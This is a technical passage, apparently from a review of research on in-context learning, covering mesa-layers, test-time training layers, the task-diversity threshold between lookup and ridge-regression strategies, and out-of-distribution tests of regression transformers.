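A network that fits a model to neighbouring pairs should also be able to solve regression problems absent from its training. Von Oswald and colleagues gave their trained transformers sequences of the form $x_1,y_1,x_2,y_2,\dots$, with $y_i=W^*x_i$ and independent random inputs. The error on each new $y_i$ fell as the number of examples grew, with the weights fixed. The networks could also learn a second task later in the same sequence.

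The transformers did this worse than a regression method should, as the proposed mechanism predicts. Token binding joins every pair of neighbours, so the inner training set also contains pairs such as $(y_1,x_2)$ and $(y_2,x_3)$, whose targets are unrelated to their inputs. In a long prompt, these spurious pairs add nothing on average to the sum of targets times inputs, but they double the sum of inputs times inputs. Least squares therefore converges to $W^*/2$ and predicts half of the right answer, which leaves a quarter of the squared error of always predicting zero.

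The transformers' error also rose briefly before it began to fall. Language models sometimes show the same pattern, known as early ascent, and ordinary least squares showed it too when von Oswald and colleagues ran it on the spurious pairs. This shared rise is better evidence for the mechanism than the fall in error alone, since any working regression method would improve with more examples. Training one extra token to separate the examples, with the rest of the network frozen, improved the results considerably.

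### The mesa-layer

If transformers spend several layers approximating least squares, a layer that computes it exactly should do the same work in one. Von Oswald and colleagues built such a layer and called it the mesa-layer. It forms keys, values and queries like ordinary attention, then finds

$$\hat\Phi_t=\arg\min_\Phi\;\frac12\sum_{t'=1}^{t}\lVert v_{t'}-\Phi k_{t'}\rVert^2+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert\Phi\rVert^2$$

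and outputs $\hat\Phi_tq_t$. This is ridge regression from keys to values, with a penalty that training sets. The layer updates the required inverse after each token by the Sherman–Morrison identity.

One softmax layer followed by one mesa-layer did better than the seven-layer transformers on all three kinds of sequence, and deeper transformers came closer to its performance. This shows that least squares suits these tasks, as their design would suggest, but not that the transformers use it, since a better method could also outperform a network that works in some other way. Small language models with mesa-layers after the first softmax layer predicted text better than those with linear attention and about as well as ordinary two-layer transformers, though four-layer transformers with MLPs did slightly better. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that these results can't establish whether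 standard language models contain mesa-optimizers.

### Optimization built into language models

The mesa-layer belongs to a family of layers that learn while processing a sequence. Their appeal is practical. Softmax attention has to keep every past token in memory, whereas these layers compress the past into a state of fixed size. DeltaNet, an earlier member of the family, stores a matrix $\Phi$ and takes one gradient step on each new pair of key and value:

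$$\Phi_t=\Phi_{t-1}-\beta_t(\Phi_{t-1}k_t-v_t)k_t^\top .$$

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) generalized the idea to "test-time training" layers, whose state can be a linear model or a two-layer MLP. Models of up to 1.3 billion weights with these layers predicted text about as well as Mamba, a leading recurrent network, at a context of 8,000 tokens, and made better use of long contexts.

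The original mesa-layer was too slow for models of this size, because it had to process tokens one after another. von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, replaced the step-by-step inverse with conjugate gradients, an iterative method for solving linear equations that can run for many positions in parallel. They also let the layer gradually forget old tokens. They trained models with a billion weights on 50 billion tokens, changing only the layer that mixes information between positions. Some of the results were as follows, where perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

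| Model | Perplexity on government reports | Reasoning over longer text (%) | Recall from the prompt (%) | Unscrambling words, 100 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 10.02 | 43.9 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 9.88 | 44.8 | 39.5 | 8.9 |
| MesaNet | 9.80 | 45.0 | 41.8 | 10.1 |
| Transformer | 9.69 | 45.5 | 52.3 | 7.0 |

MesaNet was the best of these recurrent models, but the transformer recalled far more from its prompt. MesaNet predicted better than the transformer early in a sequence and worse later, as one might expect of a model with a fixed-size state. Its solver normally took 30 steps per token. Stopping the solver once the error was small enough reduced this to about nine on average with no loss of quality, because the problems in most heads were easy to solve.

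Later designs try to reduce the computation this takes or choose a better inner objective. *Gated KalmaNet* (2025) also solves ridge regression at test time. Tumma, Loo and Rus (2026), in *Preconditioned DeltaNet*, argue that MesaNet's solver is prone to numerical instability during training, though MesaNet's designers describe it as stable. They correct for curvature separately in each coordinate, an approximation that takes much less computation, and report better language modelling than with the uncorrected versions at up to a billion weights. *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) points out that storing keys and values may not help a language model with its task of predicting the next token. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) therefore uses the network's own representation of the next position as the target. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) continues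 to train part of the model on next-token prediction as it reads. At a context of 128,000 tokens, its model ran 2.7 times as fast as one with full attention.

In all these models, people designed the inner optimizer. Training sets only the slow weights, which determine the keys, values and queries, and therefore what the inner regression fits. Von Oswald and colleagues say of MesaNet that the objectives are learned in training but the optimizers are not. These layers aren't mesa-optimizers in the 2019 sense, so their success is no evidence that a standard transformer would learn to optimize by itself. The sequence experiments do provide such evidence, at least for small networks and artificial data, because least squares isn't built into a softmax transformer.

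Even an optimizer deliberately built into a model may not work as its equations suggest. In *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026) retrained several test-time training models with the inner gradient reversed, so that each update made the fit between keys and values worse. A language model's perplexity improved slightly, from 16.43 to 16.19. Taking more inner steps at test time improved the fit but made the predictions worse. Liu and colleagues show that a broad class of these layers can be rewritten as a form of linear attention, in which the inner loop mixes features and doesn't need to store anything for retrieval.

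The second result could occur even if the loop were learning, because the rest of the network had adapted to a fixed number of steps and extra steps could do harm. The reversed gradient is stronger evidence against learning. Liu and colleagues explain that the retrained network can absorb the change of sign into its values. But the network then works equally well whether the loop lowers or raises its stated loss, so lowering that loss can't be what makes the loop useful.

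## Observations of how the algorithm forms during training

Researchers can save copies of a network during training and compare each copy with candidate algorithms. These comparisons show the order in which the parts of a learning algorithm appear. They also show that a network can behave like a general learner for part of its training and later lose that ability.

### Token binding and the drop in loss

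Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer attention network on regression prompts that put inputs and targets in separate tokens. The network therefore had to pair each input with its target before it could take a gradient step on the pairs. After training, its loss matched that of one step of gradient descent rather than two. One would expect this if the first layer only paired the tokens. Training took about ten times as long as when each input and its target already shared a token.

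"Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent" tracked when binding appeared by measuring how strongly each output of the first layer depended on each input token. Before the loss fell, the output at each position became sensitive to the next token but stayed insensitive to the others. The loss then dropped abruptly to the level achieved by one step of gradient descent.

The experiment tracked only the first layer's sensitivity, so it can't show whether binding forms before the gradient step or both develop at the same rate. Even if they develop at the same rate, binding could become visible before the loss falls. Suppose the loss is $(1-ab)^2$, where $a$ is the strength of binding, $b$ is the strength of the gradient step, and each rises from 0 to 1. The loss is still 83% of its starting value when both are at 0.3, and falls to 26% when both reach 0.7.

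In this simple model, neither binding nor the gradient step lowers the loss without the other, and much the same should be true of the real network. The gradient step needs the products $y_ix_i$, but without binding no token contains both $x_i$ and $y_i$. Binding, in turn, doesn't help until a later layer uses the pairs. When both strengths are zero, a small change to either one alone leaves the loss unchanged, so training starts on a plateau like those in the exact theory of single layers. Providing ready-made pairs removes the need for binding and most of the delay. That comparison is the best causal evidence that binding delays training, although a network with ready-made pairs also needs only one layer to reach the same loss.

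The time before training began to make progress varied greatly with the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights. Even with ready-made pairs, some single-head linear layers in a set of ten seeds made almost no progress for a long time, and then their loss dropped suddenly to that of one gradient step. Layers with two heads converged quickly and reliably. A second head may make a favourable starting direction more likely, but von Oswald and colleagues left the cause to future work.

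### Weak signals that start each part

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) give a more precise account of whether each part helps on its own, though for a different task. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, they trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, which are random sequences in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. A chain's transition matrix lists these probabilities. To predict an unfamiliar chain, a network can count which states followed earlier occurrences of the current state.

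An induction head does this if its second layer averages over all the matches it finds. Let $\delta$ be how strongly the first layer attends to the previous state, which it copies, and $\beta$ how strongly the second layer matches. Early in training both are near zero, and the network predicts only from how often each state has occurred.

A rough calculation suggests that the loss depends at first only on the product $\beta\delta$, as in the simple model above. Gibson and colleagues calculated it more carefully and found

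$$L\approx L_0-c_\beta\,\beta-c_\delta\,\delta ,$$

where $c_\beta$ and $c_\delta$ are small and positive. So each part pays off slightly on its own, for a reason that has little to do with its eventual job.

Attention to the previous state helps because random chains return to the same state after two steps slightly more often than a uniform guess would predict. With ten states, the chance is about 10.8% on average, compared with 10%. Matching helps because the untrained first layer averages all the states so far. If state A often precedes state B, the average at an occurrence of B contains slightly more A than usual. When A is the current state, a second layer that matches on A therefore attends slightly more to occurrences of B, which is likely to come next.

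Gibson and colleagues tested this by replacing the second-to-last state in each sequence with a random draw, which removes the tendency to double back. As predicted, $\delta$ then grew with the square of training time instead of linearly, while $\beta$ still grew linearly. The experiment manipulated the suspected cause, but in a simplified attention network with eight parameters besides its position weights.

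The theory also predicts that the time an induction head takes to form grows as $N/\log N$ with sequence length $N$, so sequences of 1,024 states should take a little over three times as long as sequences of 256. The prediction held in the stripped-down network and in a two-layer transformer without its first MLP. The theory doesn't cover more sophisticated optimizers and positional encodings, and its calculations don't apply directly to regression, where the inputs are independent.

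### A general method or a lookup among training tasks

These experiments on how the parts form used an essentially unlimited supply of new tasks. If the list of training tasks is finite, the network can instead work out which task on the list it has been given.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, gave transformers this choice. They drew $M$ coefficient vectors $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}$ from a standard Gaussian before training. Every training prompt then used one of these vectors, with new inputs and new noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The best possible predictor for such prompts uses the coefficients

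$$\hat w_{\text{lookup}}=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad p_i=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w^{(i)\top}x_j)^2\big)}{\sum_{l=1}^{M}\exp\!\big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j-w^{(l)\top}x_j)^2\big)} .$$

Each $p_i$ is the probability, given the examples, that the prompt comes from task $i$. Raventós and colleagues call this predictor the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, and it is essentially a lookup in a list of tasks. For new tasks drawn from the Gaussian, the best predictor is ridge regression with $\lambda=\sigma^2$.

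Suppose that there is one input, that the noise variance is 0.25, and that the two training tasks have coefficients 2 and −1. The two predictors then estimate the coefficient as follows:

| Examples in the prompt | True coefficient | Lookup | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example, (1, 2) | 2, a training task | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Four examples, all (1, 2) | 2, a training task | 2.00 | 1.88 |
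| One example, (1, 1) | 1, a new task | 1.99 | 0.80 |
| Four examples, all (1, 1) | 1, a new task | 2.00 | 0.94 |

On the training task, the lookup finds the answer after one example, while ridge regression still shrinks its estimate toward zero after four. On the new task, the lookup returns 2 because 2 fits the examples better than −1, and more examples only raise the probability it assigns to this wrong answer.

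On average, no predictor is more accurate than the lookup on training prompts. A network that behaves like ridge regression is therefore somewhat less accurate on them, although the gap shrinks as the list grows.

### The task-diversity threshold

Raventós and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on 128 million prompts, each containing up to 16 examples with eight inputs apiece. With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the lookup, doing well on those tasks and poorly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression, and it did far better on new tasks than the lookup would.

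This gradual change could mean that the network needed more time to learn a longer list. To test this, they trained networks on more prompts from the same tasks. The additional prompts moved the predictions away from ridge regression when there were up to $2^{14}$ tasks (16,384), and closer to it when there were $2^{15}$ (32,768) or more. The threshold is therefore the number of tasks above which further training on a fixed list favours the general method. Larger batches and longer training gave the same threshold.

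A smaller transformer with four layers had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and training it for four times as long didn't move the threshold. Below the threshold, the network came closest to ridge regression at a training step $t^*$ and then moved away. For up to 1,024 tasks, $t^*$ grew roughly as $M^{0.47}$, where $M$ is the number of tasks, so doubling $M$ increased $t^*$ by about 39%. Above the threshold, the network was still approaching ridge regression when training ended after two million steps. This break in the trend is evidence that the network hadn't simply been trained too briefly to turn away, but no finite run can rule out a much later turn.

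Two results suggest that the network does more than remember its training tasks imprecisely. Raventós and colleagues modelled imprecise memory by replacing each task in the lookup with a small Gaussian cloud. Even with the best amount of blurring, this predictor did worse on new tasks than the transformer. The threshold also rose only about fourfold, from $2^{14}$ to $2^{16}$ tasks, when the number of inputs increased from 8 to 32, whereas a list dense enough to cover the space of possible tasks would have to grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

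In their experiments, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. Extra width or depth raised the smaller network's threshold, but extra width didn't change the larger network's. So regularization and capacity can affect which solution training reaches, at least in regression, though these experiments don't show how.

A single linear layer has little room to memorize its training prompts. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such layers on one fixed set of prompts, repeated throughout training. The layers failed to match gradient descent when the set was very small, but matched it almost perfectly when it had more than about 2,000 prompts. With a small set, the layer presumably fitted its weights to chance features of the prompts, which is a different failure from looking up memorized answers. Bai and Huang similarly found that too few prompts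 leave some weights undetermined.

### General solutions that later disappear

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, examined the path between the two solutions more closely. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on regression with eight inputs and a noise variance of 0.125. Each longer list of training tasks contained all the shorter ones, so they could compare every network on a shared task. The number of tasks determined the course of training:

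| Training tasks | What happened during training |
|---|---|
| Very few | The network went straight to the lookup |
| 16 to 128 | It approached ridge regression, then moved to the lookup |
| 182 and 256 | It approached ridge regression and ended between the two |
| 362 or more | It approached ridge regression and stayed there |

In the second group, the error on new tasks fell and then rose again while the network kept improving on its training tasks. Good performance on new tasks at one checkpoint therefore doesn't show that the network has permanently learned a general method. Garg and colleagues' network did well after training on 10,000 coefficient vectors, but longer training might have changed that.

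Carroll and colleagues also recorded every network's predictions on the same prompts and extracted the main directions of change. One of these directions corresponded to the difference between the lookup and ridge regression, even though the analysis did not use the formula for either predictor. The two leading directions accounted for only 27.5% of the variation, so they leave out much of what changed during training.

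Carroll and colleagues' threshold is far below that of Raventós and colleagues, even though both used eight inputs. The two studies used networks of different depths and data with different amounts of noise. Carroll and colleagues also looked at where each network ended, while Raventós and colleagues looked at which way more training moved it. Because the thresholds depend on these choices, neither is a property of linear regression itself.

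To explain the temporary approach to ridge regression, Carroll and colleagues borrow a result from Bayesian statistics. After $n$ samples, a Bayesian learner prefers the solution with the lower value of

$$n\,\ell+\lambda\log n ,$$

where $\ell$ is the solution's loss and $\lambda$, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. A solution has a low $\lambda$ if many nearby settings of the weights work nearly as well. Because $n$ grows faster than $\log n$, the simpler solution can win early and the more accurate one later.

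For example, suppose the lookup's loss is 0.01 lower than ridge regression's and its $\lambda$ is 50 higher. The preference then switches from ridge regression to the lookup at about 54,500 samples. If the loss is only 0.001 lower, the switch comes at about 670,000 samples. A longer list of tasks makes the lookup more complex and reduces its advantage in loss, both of which delay the switch. With very few tasks, the lookup is simpler as well as more accurate, so ridge regression never has an advantage.

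Carroll and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ from how much the loss rises when the trained weights change slightly. Among networks that ended at the lookup, the estimate rose with the number of tasks and overtook the value for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where the temporary phase began. Contrary to expectation, it levelled off above 32 tasks, perhaps because those networks only approximated the lookup. This evidence is a correlation across trained networks, since no experiment changed a solution's complexity while holding its loss constant.

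The explanation also implies that every network would end at the lookup given enough data, as a Bayesian learner would, but networks above the threshold never switched from ridge regression to the lookup during the experiments. Carroll and colleagues suggest this could be due to limited capacity, too little training, a loss of the ability to change, or a real difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, but they reach no firm conclusion.

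Sometimes a model learns a general solution only after a less general one. Von Oswald and colleagues trained one attention layer with an MLP on 8,192 regression tasks, after carefully tuning the learning rate and batch size. The loss on new tasks first rose sharply, then suddenly fell to almost the loss reached by one step of gradient descent.

### Mixtures of strategies

Networks trained on Markov chains can use more than two strategies. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on lists of 4 to 2,048 chains with ten states each. They compared the networks with four algorithms. Each algorithm counts either single states or transitions between states, and uses the counts either to identify a training chain or to predict the next state directly.

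At each checkpoint, Park and colleagues fitted a weighted average of the four algorithms to the network's predictions, and the fits were almost perfect. With 64 training chains, the network first predicted from counts of single states, then from counts of transitions, which also works on new chains. After about 1,000 steps, it slowly shifted towards using the transitions to identify a training chain.

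Weights fitted only on training chains also predicted how the error on new chains would fall and then rise again, which is stronger evidence than the close fit. But matching the network's outputs with a weighted average doesn't prove that several algorithms run side by side inside it. Park and colleagues did find some preliminary evidence inside the network. They could reconstruct the training chains' transition matrices from MLP neurons after the shift to the lookup, but not while the general method dominated.

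In a network four times as wide, the general transition-counting method required 16 times as many chains, or 1,024. The wider network could presumably run the same general method, so Park and colleagues conclude that its greater capacity let the lookup form faster. Chains with only two states are easy to memorize, and the general method almost never dominated on them, even with 2,048 chains.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana et al., 2025) found the same division in three tasks: drawing balls from urns, linear regression and classification. In each task, networks behaved mainly like either a predictor that knows the training list or one that knows the distribution the list was drawn from. The paper models a network's output as a weighted average of the two predictors, with weights that depend on each predictor's loss and complexity. With three fitted parameters,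 this model predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including under conditions not used for the fit.

The model also predicts that the time until the lookup takes over grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. The slower $M^{0.47}$ growth that Raventós and colleagues found in regression is compatible with this, because it describes when a network is closest to ridge regression, not when the lookup takes over. Since the model doesn't use the network's weights, its success is evidence about when each strategy dominates but provides little evidence about the circuits that implement the strategies.

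### What decides the competition

Gibson and colleagues looked for those circuits in the Markov chain task by removing connections one at a time. They found that the general method relied on an induction head, while the lookup relied on a different circuit. In the lookup circuit, the first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, the second attention layer averages these codes into a "task vector", and an MLP uses the vector and the current state to predict the next one. When they replaced the task vector from one chain with that from another, the network's predictions followed the second chain, which shows that the task vector controls the prediction.

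Gibson and colleagues also found evidence for two thresholds. One is at about 94 chains. Networks trained on fewer chains memorized them and never formed an induction head, while networks trained on more formed an induction head first. They attribute this threshold to competition between the two circuits. The circuit that predicts better early on gains more influence over the output and therefore receives larger training updates, while the other receives smaller ones. A longer list of chains slows memorization but hardly affects how long an induction head takes to form.

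For Markov chains, two interventions provide causal evidence that the relative speed at which the two circuits train sets the first threshold. Slowing the training of the induction head roughly doubled the threshold without changing the network's architecture or forward computation. Giving the second MLP the identity of the current chain, which speeds up memorization, raised the threshold about tenfold. The regression experiments include no comparable test.

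Near this threshold, the random seed can determine which algorithm a network learns and when. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains with different seeds. Some formed an induction head early, while others had not formed one after 50,000 training steps, with few cases in between.

The second threshold, at about 7,000 chains, is an extrapolation. Between the two thresholds, an induction head forms, but the network later memorizes its chains. The time it took to memorize them grew roughly as $(7000-K)^{-2}$, where $K$ is the number of chains. By this formula, memorization takes four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000. Above 7,000, the network should keep the general method indefinitely. A second extrapolation, from the share of chains memorized, put the threshold at about 5,000.

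Gibson and colleagues suspect that the second threshold reflects limited capacity. In a simplified model of the lookup circuit, removing one hidden layer from the MLP that reads the task vector cut the number of chains it could handle by a factor of ten. Limited capacity may explain why general solutions eventually stop disappearing, a question Carroll and colleagues left open for regression.

Changing the training data can also preserve a general solution. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes strategies that cooperate as well as compete. In its experiments, an in-context strategy formed quickly but later gave way to one that relied more on information stored in the weights. When the prompt contained the same exemplar as the query, training no longer favoured the second strategy in the long run, and the in-context strategy persisted.

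The lookup circuit can also handle tasks the model hasn't memorized. In the simplified model of Gibson and colleagues, a task vector needed about 100 entries to hold the statistics of an unfamiliar chain, the same number as in a ten-state transition matrix. With vectors of that size and enough training chains, the model predicted new chains almost optimally without an induction head.

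## Tests of regression transformers on data unlike their training data

Least squares recovers a linear function whatever the size or direction of the inputs. A network that had fully learned this method should do well even on prompts quite unlike its training prompts. But known algorithms also fail on some prompts, and a network that runs one of them should fail on the same prompts by the same amount.

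The examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ show such a failure. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.2 moves the coefficient from 0 to 1, halfway to the correct value of 2. If the inputs triple and the true coefficient stays the same, the examples become $(3,6)$ and $(6,12)$. The loss is nine times as steep, so the same step moves the coefficient to 9, and a second step moves it to −22.5. The single layer that von Oswald and colleagues trained broke down on enlarged inputs in the same way as the corresponding gradient step, which was evidence that the two matched.

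A network may also fail because it runs a real optimizer whose settings, such as its learning rate, suit only the training data. It may instead approximate an algorithm with calculations that are accurate only for familiar values. For example, the GeLU formula for multiplication works for small numbers but gives about 0.25 for $1\times2$. Or the network may select among functions it learned in training, none of which fits the new prompt. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter can fit an algorithm's settings on ordinary prompts, hold them fixed, and check whether the algorithm predicts the network's errors on unfamiliar prompts.

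### Input size, noise and the query

Garg and colleagues trained their 12-layer transformer at one scale, then multiplied either the coefficients or the inputs by a constant. With 40 noiseless examples, least squares makes no error at any scale, but the transformer did:

| Factor | Error with scaled coefficients | Error with scaled inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
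| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

Tripling the coefficients triples every target. Gradient descent from zero, GD++, Newton's method and ridge regression would then exactly triple their predictions, because each multiplies the targets by a matrix that depends only on the inputs. An error of 0.0006 would become 0.0054, or stay the same if measured relative to the size of the targets. The transformer's error was 0.0278, which no learning rate or penalty can explain. It seems to approximate one of these methods, but less accurately when the targets are large.

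Scaling the inputs hurt the transformer more, but it didn't diverge as gradient descent with a fixed learning rate would. With the inputs tripled, gradient descent at a rate of 0.5 would multiply the error along the steepest direction by more than ten at every step on prompts like these. The transformer still did better than always predicting zero. Softmax may be part of the reason, since a softmax head outputs an average of its values and can't exceed the largest of them. Softmax can also adapt the learning rate to the prompt, as it did in the classifiers of Dragutinović and colleagues. The close match for one linear layer therefore doesn't carry over to a standard transformer. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) also points out this gap.

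Transformers are imprecise even on data like their training data. In *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues report that the squared error of transformers levelled off at $10^{-5}$, nine orders of magnitude above that of simple algorithms such as gradient descent. Their transformers also struggled to learn exact multiplication, which fits the idea that they compute an approximation.

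In one of Garg and colleagues' tests, the transformer did reproduce a failure of least squares. When they added noise to the targets, the error of least squares peaked near 20 examples, the number of coefficients to fit. At that point the examples barely determine the coefficients, so small errors in the targets can cause large errors in the fit. With one coefficient, an error of 1 in the target at $x=0.1$ shifts the fitted value by 10. The transformer's error also peaked, and away from 20 examples it closely followed that of least squares. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, would have done better, but the transformer was trained without noise, where such a penalty would not have reduced its error.

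In other tests, the query differed from the examples. When all the examples had the same pattern of positive and negative coordinates and the query usually had another, the network's error was 0.004 after 40 examples, far lower than that of nearest-neighbour methods. When the query was at right angles to every example, the network predicted roughly zero, which was correct because the prompt contained no relevant information.

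### Changes in the distribution of inputs

Garg and colleagues also drew inputs whose variance along the $i$-th direction was proportional to $1/i^2$. The transformer matched least squares up to 10 examples, then its error levelled off. If the total variance is the same as in training, the strongest direction has a variance of about 12.5 and the weakest about 0.03. Plain gradient descent at a rate of 0.5 would diverge along the strongest direction. Newton's method with too few iterations would not converge along the weakest directions, which could produce the plateau, but an imprecise approximation could produce a similar one. Measuring the error separately along each direction would help to distinguish these two explanations.

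For a single linear layer, the cause is clearer. Its preconditioner is part of its weights, and Zhang and colleagues found that the layer still fails on new covariances even after training on prompts with many different ones. Suppose that there is one input, that its variance is 0.5 in half of the prompts and 1.5 in the other half, and that the prompts are long. The best fixed preconditioner is then

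$$a=\frac{\mathbb E[\lambda^2]}{\mathbb E[\lambda^3]}=\frac{1.25}{1.75}\approx0.71 ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the variance. The layer recovers about 36% of the coefficient on the first kind of prompt and 107% on the second. More varied training can't help, because one number has to serve both.

Larger nonlinear transformers can adapt to the prompt, and they did better in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, especially after training on varied covariances. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) similarly improved results by drawing each input's variance at random between 0 and 2 for every training sequence. The improvement held on test distributions that differed from those used in training.

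Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, moved the mean of every input away from zero. Transformers got gradually worse with a mean of 2 and failed with a mean of 4, so a transformer's close match to least squares on training data doesn't show that it will do well on other data. They also compared transformers with networks built from MLPs, and found that accuracy on prompts like those in training didn't predict which architecture would do better on shifted ones.

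The result can also depend on which distribution is used for training and which for testing. After training on inputs from all 20 dimensions, Garg and colleagues' network handled inputs from random 10-dimensional subspaces well, with an error of 0.0014 after 20 examples. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, instead trained transformers on inputs from one fixed 10-dimensional subspace, then tested them on the directions at right angles to it and on the full space. The transformers failed, although least squares works equally well in every subspace.

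Hill and colleagues conclude that neither least squares nor gradient descent can explain how these networks generalize. This conclusion is too strong for gradient methods with learned settings. All the training inputs lay within a subspace, so the weights applied to components outside it had no effect on the training loss. A network could therefore take perfect gradient steps within that subspace and still process every input outside it incorrectly.

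The experiment rules out a general least-squares procedure that works on any input vectors. Hill and colleagues also found that familiar prompts produced activations with nearly the same two leading directions of variation, while unfamiliar prompts did not. A measure of this pattern correlated strongly with low loss, so its absence can warn of high loss.

### Longer prompts

Training can also fit a network to one prompt length. Repeating every example in a prompt tests for this because it changes the prompt's length but not the least-squares solution. The hand-built layer divides by a fixed $N$, so for the examples $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$ its coefficient would go from 1 to 3 with three copies of the prompt and to 5 with five. The correct coefficient is 2, so the result with five copies is further off than the coefficient of 0 the layer would have if it ignored the prompt.

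A layer that divides by the actual number of examples avoids this growth, though its step size is still tuned to the training length. A standard transformer that learns a separate code for each position may fail on long prompts because the codes for positions beyond the longest training prompt are untrained, which is unrelated to its learning rule. An experimenter has to remove that problem before using longer prompts to compare algorithms.

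### Tasks outside the training region

A test can also change the coefficients while keeping the inputs the same. Hill and colleagues trained other networks on coefficients from a 10-dimensional subspace and saw very similar failures. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, explain why such failures should occur in a single linear attention layer. They draw each task from one of several Gaussians, each confined almost entirely to its own low-dimensional subspace.

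In a long prompt with standard Gaussian inputs, the average of $y_ix_i$ is close to the true coefficient vector $w$. The layer multiplies this average by a fixed matrix. The best matrix keeps the directions in which training tasks varied and removes the rest, where the average contained only sampling error during training. If $w$ lies at an angle $\theta$ to the span of the training tasks (all weighted sums of their coefficient vectors), the layer removes a fraction $\sin^2\theta$ of $w$'s squared length, which is 25% at 30 degrees and 100% at 90 degrees.

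The layer can solve tasks within the span that never occur in training. If every training task lies along one of two perpendicular axes, the best matrix keeps both axes and so also handles a task halfway between them. A network that selected the nearest training task would return a point on one axis. The layer succeeds partly because it can learn so little. It stores only the average covariance of the tasks, so it can't represent the gap between the axes. Kwon and colleagues report that their results extend to nonlinear transformers in experiments.

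Regression transformers can do poorly on new coefficient vectors even when those vectors lie in the span of the training ones. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) drew ten-dimensional training vectors of length 1 from a spherical cap, which contains all directions within a given angle of a fixed one. Even a 15-degree cap spans all ten dimensions, but transformers trained on small caps did well only on vectors inside them. Once the angle reached about 120 degrees, they did well on the whole sphere. With noisy targets, this threshold was about 135 degrees.

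A 120-degree cap covers about 94% of a sphere in ten dimensions, so training left out little of the task space. But the threshold stayed near 120 degrees in three dimensions, where such a cap covers only 75%, so the share of possible tasks in training can't explain the threshold by itself. The threshold also stayed the same for networks with 2, 3 and 10 layers. Goddard and colleagues leave a theory of it to future work.

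The ideal Bayesian predictor knows the training cap and never estimates a coefficient vector outside it. Networks trained on caps of 45 degrees or more beat this predictor on tasks opposite the cap, so they weren't simply selecting the closest allowed task. The networks with small caps hadn't learned plain least squares, because they beat least squares on short prompts from inside the cap. They had learned something about the training region but applied it less strictly than the ideal predictor would.

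The number of training tasks matters as well as their spread. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks on 4 to 2,048 tasks from caps of different sizes. Some networks solved only their training tasks, some also solved new tasks inside the cap, and some solved tasks everywhere. With more training tasks, a narrower cap was enough for a network to solve tasks everywhere.

### Unseen function families

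Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, found stronger evidence of selection. They trained a network on linear functions, half with all 20 coefficients nonzero and half with only two nonzero. After 16 examples, it did about as well on each kind as a network trained on that kind alone. Networks trained on only one kind did poorly on the other.

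With around four nonzero coefficients, the mixed network's predictions fell between those of the two specialists. The network might have been combining the two families, so Yadlowsky and colleagues ran a clearer test with lines and cosine waves of one input. A network trained on both families could fit either, but its predictions became erratic when the examples came from a weighted sum of a line and a cosine wave in which both parts were large.

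If the network had fitted one linear model with both $x$ and a range of cosines among its features, it would have fitted sums of linear functions and cosines as easily as either alone. Its failure on sums is therefore evidence against that kind of optimizer and in favour of selecting a function family first, though it could still optimize within that family. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe this combination. On unfamiliar functions, their GPT-2 model performed as though it had taken a function type from training and fitted it to the examples by gradient descent.

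Yadlowsky and colleagues also tested networks on rare and extreme functions from one family. The training functions had an average frequency of 1, and only about 100 of a billion had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The networks still worked at fairly rare frequencies but failed at the extremes.

A transformer's success on a new family of functions can be misleading if its training family contains the new one. Garg and colleagues trained a transformer only on neural networks with ReLU units, then tested it on linear functions. Its error fell from 0.34 with 20 examples to 0.01 with 100, much like that of a neural network trained on the same examples. But two ReLU units can represent any linear function exactly, because $w^\top x=\max(0,w^\top x)-\max(0,-w^\top x)$, so the transformer could treat linear functions as unusual members of its training family.

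### Deliberately altered examples

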